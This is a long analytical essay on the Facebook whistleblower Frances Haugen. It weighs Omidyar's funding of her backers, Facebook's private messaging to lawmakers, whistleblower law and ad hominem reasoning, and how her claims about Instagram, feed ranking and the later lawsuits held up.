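Summaries of Politico's report differ on who gave Whistleblower Aid $150,000 in 2020. Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* (2021) names Luminate, The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* names Omidyar's foundation, and The Hill names Omidyar himself. In each version the money was Omidyar's, and it went to a charity that represents many whistleblowers. Haugen's lawyers were otherwise working without pay, and they had raised more than $57,000 from the public by 21 October.

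Haugen also had more direct help from Luminate in Europe and from Burton, who handled her publicity in the United States. The *New York Times*, in a passage Greenwald quotes, reported that Burton's firm was "being paid by donors, including the nonprofit groups backed by Mr. Omidyar". Omidyar also gave money to the Center for Humane Technology, where Burton ran public affairs. Haugen appeared on the center's podcast that October.

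Haugen told the *Times*, in remarks that Business Insider reported, that she was living on her own money ("I did buy crypto at the right time") and had accepted help from Omidyar's nonprofits only for travel and similar expenses. This is consistent with her statement that she took no money from them if the nonprofits paid those bills directly. Neither statement fully describes the help she received, because donors were also paying for the publicists, and she needed publicity most. Politico called the help "an edge that many corporate whistleblowers lack", in the opening paragraphs quoted in RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower*.

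Her savings weaken Greenwald's argument as it applies to her. She had already left Facebook, and if she was telling the truth about her finances, she could have lost Omidyar's support without losing her income. The argument applies better to her publicists, since donors were paying their fees.

Haugen was in touch with Jeff Horwitz of the *Journal* from late 2020 and left Facebook with her files in May 2021. According to Newser, a single unnamed source told Politico that Omidyar's organisations offered her "financial investments" only after she went public in October. If so, the offer could not have affected what she copied. The 2020 gift came earlier, but nobody has reported that Omidyar knew of Haugen when he made it.

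Omidyar's organisations were certainly looking for people like Haugen. *The Tech We Want*, a set of Omidyar Network slides from February 2021, proposes offering technology whistleblowers legal guidance and press training, as well as direct payments to those who had lost their jobs for speaking out. The plan was for whistleblowers in general, which makes it less likely that Omidyar built an operation around Haugen in particular, but his staff were preparing to support disclosures like hers eight months before most people had heard of her.

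Omidyar Network and Luminate were open about their aims. In 2020, Omidyar Network circulated a paper on how Facebook might have broken competition law, and on the day of Politico's report it published a post thanking whistleblowers for challenging the "tremendous, unchecked power" of a few companies. Fast Company's *Meet the tech billionaire behind the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021) quotes a statement in which Luminate promised to "directly support" public debate about Haugen's disclosures. Facebook was therefore right that a wealthy opponent was helping her. But calling her his proxy implies that she was acting on his behalf, and neither Politico's findings nor Greenwald's article contains evidence of that.

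Haugen's critics were also right that professionals had planned her appearance. She had a new website with a page for media requests, and she appeared on television and before the Senate within three days. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the journalists who later shared her documents talked in a Slack group called "Apparently We're a Consortium Now". But a campaign can be well planned without being partisan, and Facebook had a far larger communications staff than she did.

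### What Facebook said in private

The *Journal* reported in December 2021, in an article that Fox Business reprinted, that Facebook's staff were privately pressing both the partisan claim and the claim about Omidyar. The claim about Omidyar resembled one from 2018, when a consulting firm working for the company linked Facebook's critics to the financier George Soros.

Most of the account rests on people the *Journal* did not name:

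| What the *Journal* reported | Who told it |
|---|---|
| Staff told people on the right that Haugen was trying to help Democrats | Unnamed people familiar with the conversations |
| Josh Althouse, a policy manager in Facebook's Washington office, made some of the calls | Unnamed people familiar with the conversations |
| Lobbyists warned Democratic aides about Republican anger over the Rittenhouse ban | No source given for the warning itself |
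| The aim was to split lawmakers along party lines and prevent an alliance | Unnamed Republicans and Democrats familiar with the company's outreach |
| Representatives told reporters that Haugen was Omidyar's proxy | Unnamed people familiar with the discussions |
| The company considered suing Haugen and decided against it | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The company contacted David Bozell, president of the conservative group ForAmerica | Bozell himself, who said they did not discuss Haugen |

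Bozell, the only person who described a contact under his own name, therefore did not confirm the central claim, and he would not say what he and the company did discuss. There are still reasons to believe the account. The *Journal* named Althouse, a former aide to the Republican House speaker Paul Ryan whose job included relations with prominent conservatives, and a newspaper would be reckless to name him on weak evidence. A Facebook spokesman disputed whether officials at a formal meeting had discussed hiring a senior outsider, but the account contains no denial of the calls.

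The evidence about the company's aim is weaker. It came from people who knew about the outreach, and those who received it would have known what Facebook's staff said but could only infer why. Clegg had complained in September that the *Journal* was ascribing motives to Facebook's leaders, and here the complaint has some merit. A company trying to divide the two parties would give them different messages, but so would one doing ordinary lobbying, in which staff talk to each party about what it cares about. Both messages may also have been partly true, since Haugen did support Democrats, and Republicans may well have been angry about Rittenhouse.

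Connor notes in *Facebook whistleblower*, an October 2026 profile in *Prospect* magazine, that Facebook never filed a lawsuit. This fits the *Journal*'s story, but it would also be true if nobody at the company had thought of suing.

The *Journal* suggested that the calls led to hostile coverage, but acknowledged that some conservative commentators already had doubts. The Free Beacon and The National Pulse both published on 4 October, the day the calls began. Neither needed Facebook's help, because anyone can search federal records of political donations, and Johnson's sources said Burton had been open about his work. Facebook's calls may have encouraged some writers and given others a story, but conservatives would probably have made the same criticisms without them.

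Some conservatives were not persuaded by this argument. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican who sat on the subcommittee that heard Haugen, told the *Journal* that "the documents speak for themselves". Bozell said Facebook most feared that conservatives and liberals would join forces to break it up. Researchers later tested the partisan message on members of the public in an experiment.

In the same week, a widely shared image claimed that Facebook had planted Haugen to accuse it of censoring too little, which would give it an excuse to censor more. Posts with the image drew nearly 25,000 interactions on Facebook and Instagram, according to McCarthy (2021) in *No evidence whistleblower Frances Haugen was planted by Facebook*, a fact-check for PolitiFact. Facebook denied the claim, McCarthy found no evidence for it, and PolitiFact rated it "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating. The people sharing the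 image had started from the same belief as The Daily Wire, that Haugen wanted more censorship, and asked who would gain. They settled on Facebook rather than the Democratic Party, which is a good reason to distrust this way of finding out whom someone works for.

### Her proposals and her allegations

The conservative critique and Greenwald's both depend on what Haugen wanted governments to do. Her written statement to the Senate emphasized access to information most, complaining that regulators could not see Facebook's own data on the safety of its products, let alone conduct an independent audit. That December she told a House committee that no reform would work unless Facebook had to share data to support its claims and accept "oversight of its business decisions" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021).

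She also preferred changing how Facebook spreads posts to having it take them down. In Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026), she told Robby Soave, an editor at the libertarian magazine, that design changes can often reduce harm without censorship, and she argued against sweeping bans on social media for minors. The interview is weak evidence of what she wanted in 2021, since she had had five years to adjust to her critics. But she gave similar examples in 2021, such as requiring people to open a link before sharing it. That rule applies to left-wing and right-wing articles alike, and Facebook does not have to decide whether either is true.

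Her critics have two reasonable replies. One is that ranking can silence people too, because hiding a post from everyone has much the same effect as removing it. If Facebook changes its formula to reduce misinformation, then to measure whether the change worked, someone has to decide what counts as misinformation. The other is that, as The Federalist pointed out, her complaints to the SEC included the charge that Facebook was bad at removing hate speech, which does sound like a request for more removal. Legally, though, the complaint was that Facebook had misled investors about how much it removed. Someone who thinks Facebook should leave all such posts up could still agree that it must not exaggerate how many it takes down.

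Haugen's politics and backers are relevant to some of these proposals. A regulator with power over Facebook's business decisions could favour one party, so people asked to create such a regulator are entitled to know that a Democratic publicist and a billionaire opponent of Facebook are promoting the idea. They have good reason to read the details closely, especially how a law would define harm and who would appoint the officials. Suspicion of partisanship is a much weaker objection to a data-sharing requirement, because researchers of any party could use the data, including those who think Facebook is biased against conservatives. In either case, the text of a bill is better evidence of what it would do than a supporter's donations.

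No one has reported that Burton, Luminate or Omidyar helped Haugen choose which files to copy, and none of them wrote the Facebook research behind her factual allegations. Her politics matter most where she explained the company's reasons without a document that stated them, as when she inferred that Facebook relaxed its election safeguards to regain growth. The safeguards soon became part of the argument over who was to blame for the attack on the Capitol, and a Democrat might find her explanation easy to believe. Senators had good reason to seek confirmation from someone involved in the decision.

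The partisan claim would be more serious if there were evidence that her publicists were working with her before she left Facebook in May 2021. They might then have told her what to look for, and critics could fairly ask which files she passed over because they did not suit the campaign. Johnson could not find out when Burton's work began.

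## The case that her motives did not matter

Haugen's defenders answered the attacks on her motives by pointing to the documents, which Senator Mike Lee said "speak for themselves". Facebook's own staff had written the research, and the company conceded that it was genuine when it called the files stolen. People could therefore find out what the researchers had reported without trusting Haugen.

Haugen's initial anonymity helped this argument. She kept her identity secret until she appeared on *60 Minutes*, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's new whistleblower is renewing scrutiny of the social media giant* (2021), so members of the public who read the *Journal*'s series in September had to judge the documents without knowing who had copied them. Lee cited the *Journal*'s reports that month when he questioned Steve Satterfield, Facebook's vice president of privacy and public policy,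 at a hearing, according to Deseret News (2021).

Poisoning the well means attacking a person before the audience has formed its own view. Scientific American gives the example of reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist before they see his new film. Readers who had followed the series already had an opinion of the documents when the phone calls about Haugen's politics began, so Facebook's staff could not poison the well for them.

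### What readers could check without her

Some of Haugen's claims require almost no trust in her. She told Lee in October that Facebook's automated systems, working without human reviewers, caught only 10 to 20 per cent of material such as advertisements showing drug paraphernalia to children. She said the figure came from her documents, so anyone who has them can look for it. Checking her charge that Facebook misled the public about its research takes a little more work, because a reader has to compare the documents with executives' public statements, but both are available.

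Reporters from NPR and other news organisations went through thousands of the documents themselves. According to the account carried by Michigan Public (2021), one of their main findings was that rank-and-file employees had warned their leaders about the company's effects on society and politics. Those employees were writing for colleagues and presumably did not expect Haugen to copy their work. If anyone's motives could have distorted the warnings, it was theirs. A researcher who wants a bigger budget or a change to a product may well exaggerate a problem, but Haugen's politics don't help establish whether that happened.

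Her case never rested on the documents alone, though. Haugen (2021), in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, told a House subcommittee in December that the documents she had given Congress "speak for themselves", but in the next paragraph she said that her account of them also drew on her work at other technology companies. At the October hearing, Blumenthal had also cited both her credibility and the documents. According to the US Senate transcript, he praised her "compelling credible voice" and then told her that she was "armed with documents and evidence". If her experience and credibility made the case stronger, good reasons to doubt them must make it at least a little weaker.

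In her December testimony, Haugen also compared Facebook with tobacco companies. When those companies claimed that filtered cigarettes were safer, she said, scientists could test the cigarettes and show that they were still dangerous, but nobody outside Facebook could run a similar test on its products. She was arguing that the company should be forced to share data, though the same problem applies to her own files. Outsiders could read what Facebook's researchers had concluded but could not repeat the research to check the conclusions.

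### How the law treats a whistleblower's motive

Haugen's defenders could also point to the law, which protects many whistleblowers whatever their reasons for speaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing an employee for reporting conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" violates an SEC rule, a federal law against shareholder fraud, or one of four criminal fraud statutes. The employee may report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor.

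*Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, gives the full text of the provision, which contains no test of motive. The words "bad faith" occur once, in a clause about claimants who delay their own cases. The list of people who may receive a report does not include journalists, so the provision fits Haugen's disclosures to the SEC and Congress better than her disclosures to the *Journal*.

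The Dodd-Frank Act works in much the same way. To be protected from retaliation under an SEC rule (2021), people must "reasonably believe" the information they provide relates to a possible breach of securities law. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), they must also have reported it to the agency in writing before the employer retaliated. An employee who wins a case can get the job back and twice the pay they lost.

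Dodd-Frank even gives people a selfish reason to report wrongdoing. Under the SEC's (2020) rules, whistleblowers who qualify for an award receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money that the government collects in sanctions. Congress intended these payments to encourage people to come forward, so it can hardly have meant to deny protection to everyone who wanted the money.

Haugen had already resigned, so she had little use for the right to get her job back. A lawsuit was the more serious threat, and Facebook considered one. Another SEC rule forbids anyone, including a former employer, to stop a person from telling the agency's staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. This rule also applies regardless of motive, but only the SEC can enforce it, and it does not cover conversations with newspapers.

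British law once made motive decisive. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers had to make their disclosures in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the court took this to mean that workers would probably fail the test if their main purpose was not to put the wrong right. According to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, a worker lost the case if a tribunal found that they had acted mainly from an ulterior motive, even if the disclosure was accurate.

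Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his elderly patients, criticised this test for focusing on the messenger rather than the message. She thought the public would benefit from disclosures even when the whistleblower's motives were not "entirely altruistic". The law firm Skadden (2013), which quotes her, adds that motives are rarely clear-cut, because the employer's own conduct has often helped to ruin its relationship with the worker. Under the test, an employer could defeat a worker's claim by citing a grudge that the employer itself had provoked.

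Section 18 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* removed good faith from the conditions for protection. A worker found to have acted in bad faith can still win, but the tribunal may reduce the compensation by up to 25 per cent if it considers this "just and equitable".

Section 17 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* added the condition that the worker reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest. According to 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, the government thought that requiring both this belief and good faith might discourage people from speaking. The new condition is easier for an angry employee to meet, because someone who hates a manager can still believe, correctly, that the public ought to know what the manager did.

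European law is the most explicit about motives. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its binding articles. Under recital 32, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the report is true, but the whistleblower's motives "should be irrelevant" to the decision about protection. The protection covers people who make an honest mistake but not those who knowingly report false information.

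Laws that protect whistleblowers regardless of motive give Haugen's defenders only limited support, because they can also protect a disclosure that is honestly mistaken. Legislators disregard motive because they want regulators to receive as many useful tips as possible, including tips from people who have a grudge or want an award. Regulators can then demand records and interview witnesses to find out which tips are true. Newspaper readers can't do this, and the laws don't address how much they should believe. Lawyers routinely question witnesses about bias in court, and this is not generally thought to conflict with protecting the same witnesses from dismissal.

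### When it is fair to attack the speaker

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by attacking the person who made it. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) argues that such arguments are not always fallacies, though many logic textbooks classify them all that way. He gives the cross-examination of a witness as a case where attacking someone's credibility is often reasonable. In its simplest form, he writes, the argument goes from the premise that a person has a bad character to the conclusion that nobody should accept the person's argument. He lists three questions for judging it: how good the evidence for the attack is, whether character is relevant to the discussion, and whether the conclusion is that people should reject the claim outright or only give less weight to the person's support for it.

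Federal records of Haugen's donations support the partisan claim on the first of these questions. The answer to the second depends on which of her statements is in dispute. Many of her critics got the third wrong. Her donations to Democrats might justify some extra caution about her opinions, but not dismissing Facebook's research, as Dougherty encouraged readers to do when he told them not to "fall for" the whistleblower operation.

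Walton also discusses the charge of hypocrisy, which he calls the circumstantial ad hominem, though textbooks often use that name for a charge of bias. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child would be wrong to dismiss the parent's argument as worthless, since the parent may have excellent medical evidence, but could reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity. The parent could answer that doubt by explaining that nicotine is addictive. Haugen was open to the same charge, but she answered it before anyone pressed her, when she told Thune that by criticising ranking systems she was damning ten years of her own work. People rarely invent reasons to criticise their own careers, so this probably makes her a little more believable on the subject.

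Jason (2011) writes in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* that when people ask others to accept something on their word, "the person is the evidence", so listeners should ask about bias, expertise and how well the person could see what happened. But they should ask only about things that bear on whether the statement is true. If a woman testifies that she saw a man rob a liquor store, her lack of compassion is irrelevant, though her honesty matters.

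By this standard, Haugen's motives are relevant to some of her testimony. She was an eyewitness to the understaffing of her counter-espionage team and offered an expert opinion when she criticised ranking systems, so it is fair to ask whether her politics or her backers affected what she said on those subjects. When she passed on research about Instagram, the evidence was the research rather than her word. Jason's limit also rules out some of what the conservative outlets published, such as the old tax lien that The Daily Wire found, which seems to have no bearing on anything she told the Senate.

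Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, is more generous to people who make such attacks. He thinks actual allegations of bias are usually warnings to examine a claim carefully, and would be mistakes only if someone offered them as proof that the claim was false. He once saw a climate scientist show a slide with the claim that most critics of climate predictions had backers with "much to lose". Hitchcock asked whether this was a warning to examine the critics' arguments closely, and the scientist said yes.

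On that view, Johnson did nothing wrong when she reported in the Free Beacon that a Democratic publicist was advising Haugen. Her report gave readers a reason to check Haugen's claims more carefully. But the warning is useful only to readers who then check them. Someone who hears about the publicist and then ignores the documents has treated the warning as a refutation, which Hitchcock agrees is an error.

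Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Experiments can test how audiences respond in practice.

The defenders' argument also has a practical weakness. Most people were never going to read thousands of pages of internal research, so they had to rely on Haugen and on journalists. Christopher Johnson, the philosopher whom Jason's article answers, argued that people without the time or skill to judge the evidence can reasonably consider the character of those presenting it. This would make Haugen's motives relevant to nearly everyone who heard her.

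Jason replies that people who cannot judge the evidence are usually no better at judging which character traits matter. He imagines a senator with no scientific training who has to vote on a climate bill after hearing from two climatologists. The senator should call more experts, perhaps a dozen for such a serious decision, rather than try to work out which of the two is the more creative or conservative thinker. The experts should come from different institutions so that they are less likely to share a bias. Jason cites psychological research suggesting that three to six opinions provide most of the benefit. Ordinary citizens, who cannot summon witnesses, can compare what several newspapers found in the same documents.

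### A worked example

Probability theory can show how much a motive should matter. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of one is useless because it is equally likely either way. The paper shows that a message's content and its source's reliability combine into a single ratio. A listener multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by that ratio to get the new odds.

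Suppose someone alleges that the managers of a large company usually reject safety improvements that would cost money. The company and all the figures here are invented. A listener starts by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the allegation is true, which is odds of 3 to 7. The listener then receives one of four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Chance of getting it if the claim is true | Chance of getting it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
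|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral insider makes the allegation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 84% |
| A motivated insider makes the allegation | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 46% |
| A damaging memo turns up without a search | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% |
| A motivated searcher picks the same memo from millions of files | 0.9 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 61% |

For the neutral insider, multiplying 12 by 3/7 gives odds of about 5.1 to 1, or a probability of 84 per cent. Neutral insiders may keep quiet even when the allegation is true, since speaking is risky, but they hardly ever make it when it is false. Motivated insiders are more willing to speak in both cases. They would make the allegation nearly half the time even if it were false, so their allegations are much weaker evidence.

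The insider's testimony still raises the listener's belief from 30 to 46 per cent. To push that belief below 30 per cent, a critic would have to show that the insider was more likely to make the allegation if it was false than if it was true. Hahn and colleagues note that this is how people treat someone they believe to be a liar. Bias alone rarely makes an insider that unreliable. Proving that a whistleblower is biased therefore gives listeners a reason to move back towards their original opinion, but not a reason to think the company innocent.

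The memo is a different kind of evidence, because the searcher's motive cannot change what it says. But the motive does affect how likely the searcher is to find such a memo. Even a careful company with millions of files will probably have a few in which an employee describes something alarming, and a determined person has a fair chance of finding one. In the example, searching raises the chance of getting the memo from 0.5 to 0.9 if the allegation is true, and from 0.05 to 0.25 if it is false. Because the chance rises by a larger factor when the allegation is false, the memo's likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 3.6, even though the memo is just as genuine.

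In this example, motive reduces the effect of an insider's word by 38 percentage points and the effect of the memo by 20. Authentic documents therefore make an attack on motive much weaker, but it keeps some force because a motivated person can choose which documents other people see.

The result depends on the figures, and two extreme cases help in judging Haugen's claims. If almost every large company had a memo like this, a motivated searcher might have a 0.9 chance of finding one whether or not the allegation was true. The ratio would then be one, and the listener should stay at 30 per cent. If the allegation is only that the company's researchers once reported that a product was harming people, the searcher's motive makes no difference, because nobody can find a genuine report of that kind unless the allegation is true. Haugen's claim that Facebook's research had found harm to some teenagers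 is close to this second case, while her claim that the company consistently chose profit over safety is closer to the first.

Counting Haugen's word and her documents as two independent pieces of evidence would also be a mistake. In the invented example, a listener who multiplied the motivated insider's ratio of 2 by the memo's 3.6 would get 76 per cent. That is too high if the insider and the searcher are the same person, because one motive has influenced both what she says and what she found. Haugen's descriptions of the documents could help people understand them, but could not show that she had chosen them fairly.

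Independent witnesses provide much stronger evidence. If a neutral insider who had never seen the memo then made the same allegation, the listener's belief would rise from 61 to 95 per cent. Haugen had some support of this kind. Fox Business reported that some former employees publicly vouched for the research findings in her documents, and that some of them also criticised how the documents had become public. People who disapproved of the leak had no obvious wish to help her, so their support is stronger evidence than praise from her allies.

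After Haugen's hearing, Blumenthal said that he might call Zuckerberg to testify. Tech Policy Press urged him to call the researchers who had written the documents instead. They could have explained how they did their research and whether Haugen had understood it, so senators would not have needed to take her word for it. But Haugen had chosen which papers to copy, so these researchers would have been a selected group too. To find out whether those papers were typical, senators would also have had to question researchers whose work she had not copied.

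## Whether her claims were borne out

Since 2021, Facebook has published some of the research that Haugen copied, and judges, juries and state governments have examined several of her allegations. How well the evidence supports her claims depends on whether they concern what the company knew, what harm its products did, or what anyone should do about it. Internal documents are good evidence of what researchers told their colleagues, but much weaker evidence that the researchers were right, and they may not help at all in choosing a remedy.

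### Instagram and teenage girls

The best-known line in the documents is the headline of a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported it in an article that drew on focus groups, online surveys and diary studies. The article concluded that Facebook was "acutely aware" of failings in the products its business depended on.

Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), explained in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the slide's "one in three" meant a third of the girls who already had problems with body image, not a third of all teenage girls. The researchers first asked people whether they were struggling with each of a list of issues, then asked those who said yes whether Instagram made that issue better, made it worse or had no effect. Of the girls who had problems with body image,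 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better about the issue and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference.

Raychoudhury complained that the *Journal* had not made this explicit. But in the sentence she quotes, the *Journal* said that the slide summarised research "about teen girls who experience the issues". The headline written by Facebook's own staff left this out. Other accounts later omitted it too. A ruling in a lawsuit by Meta's shareholders, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), repeats their allegation about one in three teenage girls without mentioning whom the researchers had asked.

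The sample was also small. According to the notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the survey asked each person only some of the questions, so fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered those about body image. The "one in three" were therefore probably fewer than 50 girls. Even with a random sample of 150, the true figure could easily have been anywhere between 25 and 40 per cent.

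Several of the other findings that the *Journal* reported also describe teenagers who were already unhappy:

| Finding | Whom it describes | What else Facebook reported |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of British and 6% of American users traced a wish to kill themselves to Instagram | Teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts | They were about 1% of the 2,605 teenagers in the survey, or roughly 26 people |
| Teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression | 40 users in focus groups, all struggling with body image, self-esteem, low mood or similar problems | The same users called Instagram's overall effect on them positive |
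| More than 40% said that feeling unattractive began on Instagram | British and American users who reported feeling unattractive | Teenagers were more likely to say that Instagram improved how they felt about their lives than that it worsened it |
| 14% said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | American boys | 50% said it made them feel better |

Bickert's remark to Yahoo Finance about a survey of about 40 struggling users referred to the focus groups. Her number was right, but the documents also included a survey about 65 times as large. She was probably citing a larger survey like that one when she told CNN that most teenagers were having a good experience. If so, her two statements were consistent, but she used the smallest study to belittle the research and a larger one to defend Instagram.

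Raychoudhury also reported that eight in ten American teenagers in a survey said Instagram made them feel better about themselves or had no effect. This is probably the source of Senator Hickenlooper's figure, though he remembered it as eight in ten whose lives were better. The correct version supports Haugen's reply slightly better, because the other two in ten said Instagram made them feel worse, but feeling worse is not the same as having a mental illness.

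Facebook released the two main slide decks on 29 September 2021, the day before Davis testified, with a note on each slide. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* quotes a note telling readers not to treat one slide's figures as estimates of the average teenager's experience. In other notes, Facebook repeats that the research did not evaluate causal claims about health or well-being. This objection is sound, because an unhappy girl may blame Instagram for feelings she would have had anyway, or may not notice a real effect. To find out whether Instagram affected her, researchers would need to compare her with similar girls who used it less.

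The objection applies equally to Facebook's favorable reading of the survey. Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, struggling girls were more likely to say that Instagram made things better than that it made them worse. Her conclusion that Instagram "helps many teens" is also a causal claim based on the same survey.

Haugen was right that Facebook's researchers had warned colleagues about Instagram and teenage girls. Specifically, they had reported that a substantial minority of troubled girls believed Instagram made them feel worse. When Blumenthal asked whether the research had ever found that the company's platforms could harm children's mental health, the careful answer would have been that children in the research had said so.

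In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Asks Court to Toss Verdict in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that the jury also found a failure to warn of the dangers to minors, and told Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, $1.8 million.

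In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026), the companies had relied on free speech and on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The judge held that neither barred claims about the design of the platforms. Meta appealed in July.

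Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. The jury did not link it to a single app. It held two companies responsible, and had to find only that their negligence was a substantial factor, not the sole cause. More importantly, the verdict concerns one woman, so it does not show how many girls Instagram has harmed or whether the average girl would be happier without it.

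The same month, a New Mexico jury made the broader finding that Meta knew its platforms were damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The jury set a penalty of $375 million, which the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) breaks down as 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. In a second phase, a judge ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, ordered five years of supervised reform and brought the total to $942 million. That summary was written by the state's lawyers, who won the case, but the jury's finding covers both what Meta knew and what harm it did, which the leaked slides could not.

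### The 2018 ranking change

Haugen alleged that Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, which the company said would encourage "meaningful social interactions", also rewarded divisive posts.

Facebook's researchers had written much the same thing. According to a summary by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the shareholders' complaint cited internal research finding that posts expressing "anger and outrage" were far more likely to score highly. One report, "What is Collateral damage?", found "compelling evidence" that the algorithm itself had helped harmful content to spread. Other papers from 2018 and 2019 warned of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". These papers are good evidence that people inside the company saw the problem, but they are not independent support for Haugen because the shareholders took them from the *Journal*'s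 reports.

In September 2024 the judge dismissed every claim in the lawsuit about the algorithm, but she did not decide whether the algorithm had spread divisive posts, as Haugen alleged. The shareholders were trying to prove that executives had made false statements in 2021, but they quoted papers from 2017 to 2019 without saying who wrote them or what data they used. The judge added that an algorithm could have bad side effects even while the company worked to reduce extremist content, so the papers did not contradict what the executives had said.

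The judge also dismissed a claim about Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had made the 2018 change "knowing that people would spend less time" on the site. The shareholders had alleged nothing to show that the statement was untrue or that he did not believe it. Zuckerberg's statement matches what Bickert told NPR, and it makes it less likely that Facebook designed the change to profit from anger. It does not contradict Haugen's account, because she had criticised Facebook for leaving the system in place once it knew about the side effects.

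A paper written in 2017 cannot describe the effects of a change made in 2018, so at least some of this research must concern faults that Facebook's ranking already had. The change may have made those faults worse, but showing that would require comparing the feed before and after it.

It is even harder to say whether the change made people more hostile to each other. If Dougherty was right that people were already angry and used Facebook to say so, angry posts would still have drawn many comments, and Facebook's researchers would have found much the same pattern. Their papers can show what the system promoted, but to learn how it affected users' opinions, researchers would have to change some people's feeds and leave others unchanged.

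### Chronological feeds

Haugen's preferred remedy was chronological ranking, which shows users posts by time rather than in an order that software chooses to hold their attention. Researchers tested this on some users' feeds during the 2020 election and reported in *Science* in 2023 that it had little effect on political polarisation.

This is the best evidence against her remedy, at least as a cure for polarisation, but the timing of the experiments limits what they can show. Facebook had emergency safeguards in place around the election, and Pietsch said it kept some of them through February. If those safeguards worked, the ordinary feed was less divisive than usual, and replacing it would have made less difference than at other times. The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same, so they could not measure how the posts themselves might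 change if Facebook dropped its ranking for everybody. Politicians and publishers would then lose a reason to write posts that start arguments.

Haugen's concerns went beyond polarisation. A chronological feed might help teenagers stop scrolling even if it doesn't change their view of the other party. In an August 2026 settlement with the states, Meta agreed to offer something close to one. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will be able to choose a feed that does not use personal data to keep them scrolling. The feed is optional, but a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. will apply unless a parent lifts them.

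The settlement also bans Meta from showing users under 18 how many likes a post has. If Haugen was right about the research behind Project Daisy, Facebook's earlier plan to remove likes, the states have won a remedy that the company already had reason to think would not work. The shareholders similarly alleged that Meta knew some measures did not improve well-being but promoted them because doing so "could make them look good". The settlement provides for an independent auditor to assess how well its safety features work.

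### Profit, safety and what Facebook told people

Haugen's complaints to the SEC accused Facebook of misleading its investors. She filed two more in February 2022 (Popovich, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*). The SEC appears never to have brought a public case based on her complaints, though Just Security explains that it can pass such complaints to the Justice Department or state attorneys general. A Thomson Reuters commentator who read redacted copies doubted from the start that they described securities fraud, however much damage Facebook had done to society.

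Shareholders tested the same charge in court. Ohio's public pension fund sued in 2021, with a complaint that drew largely on Haugen's material, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. The shareholders challenged 60 statements by Meta and its executives. At that stage the judge had to assume that the facts they alleged were true, and asked whether those facts would make each statement false or misleading:

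| Subject | Statements challenged | Statements the judge found adequately alleged to be false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions from the rules for prominent users | 16 | 2 |
| The algorithm and the removal of harmful posts | 23 | None |
| Instagram's effect on young users | 17 | At least 11 |
| Growth and duplicate accounts | 4 | None |

The statements the judge dropped included Clegg's denial that Facebook "systematically and willfully" ignores inconvenient research, because the shareholders had not alleged enough to contradict it. Haugen's files showed that managers had turned down particular proposals, but this does not prove a policy of ignoring bad news.

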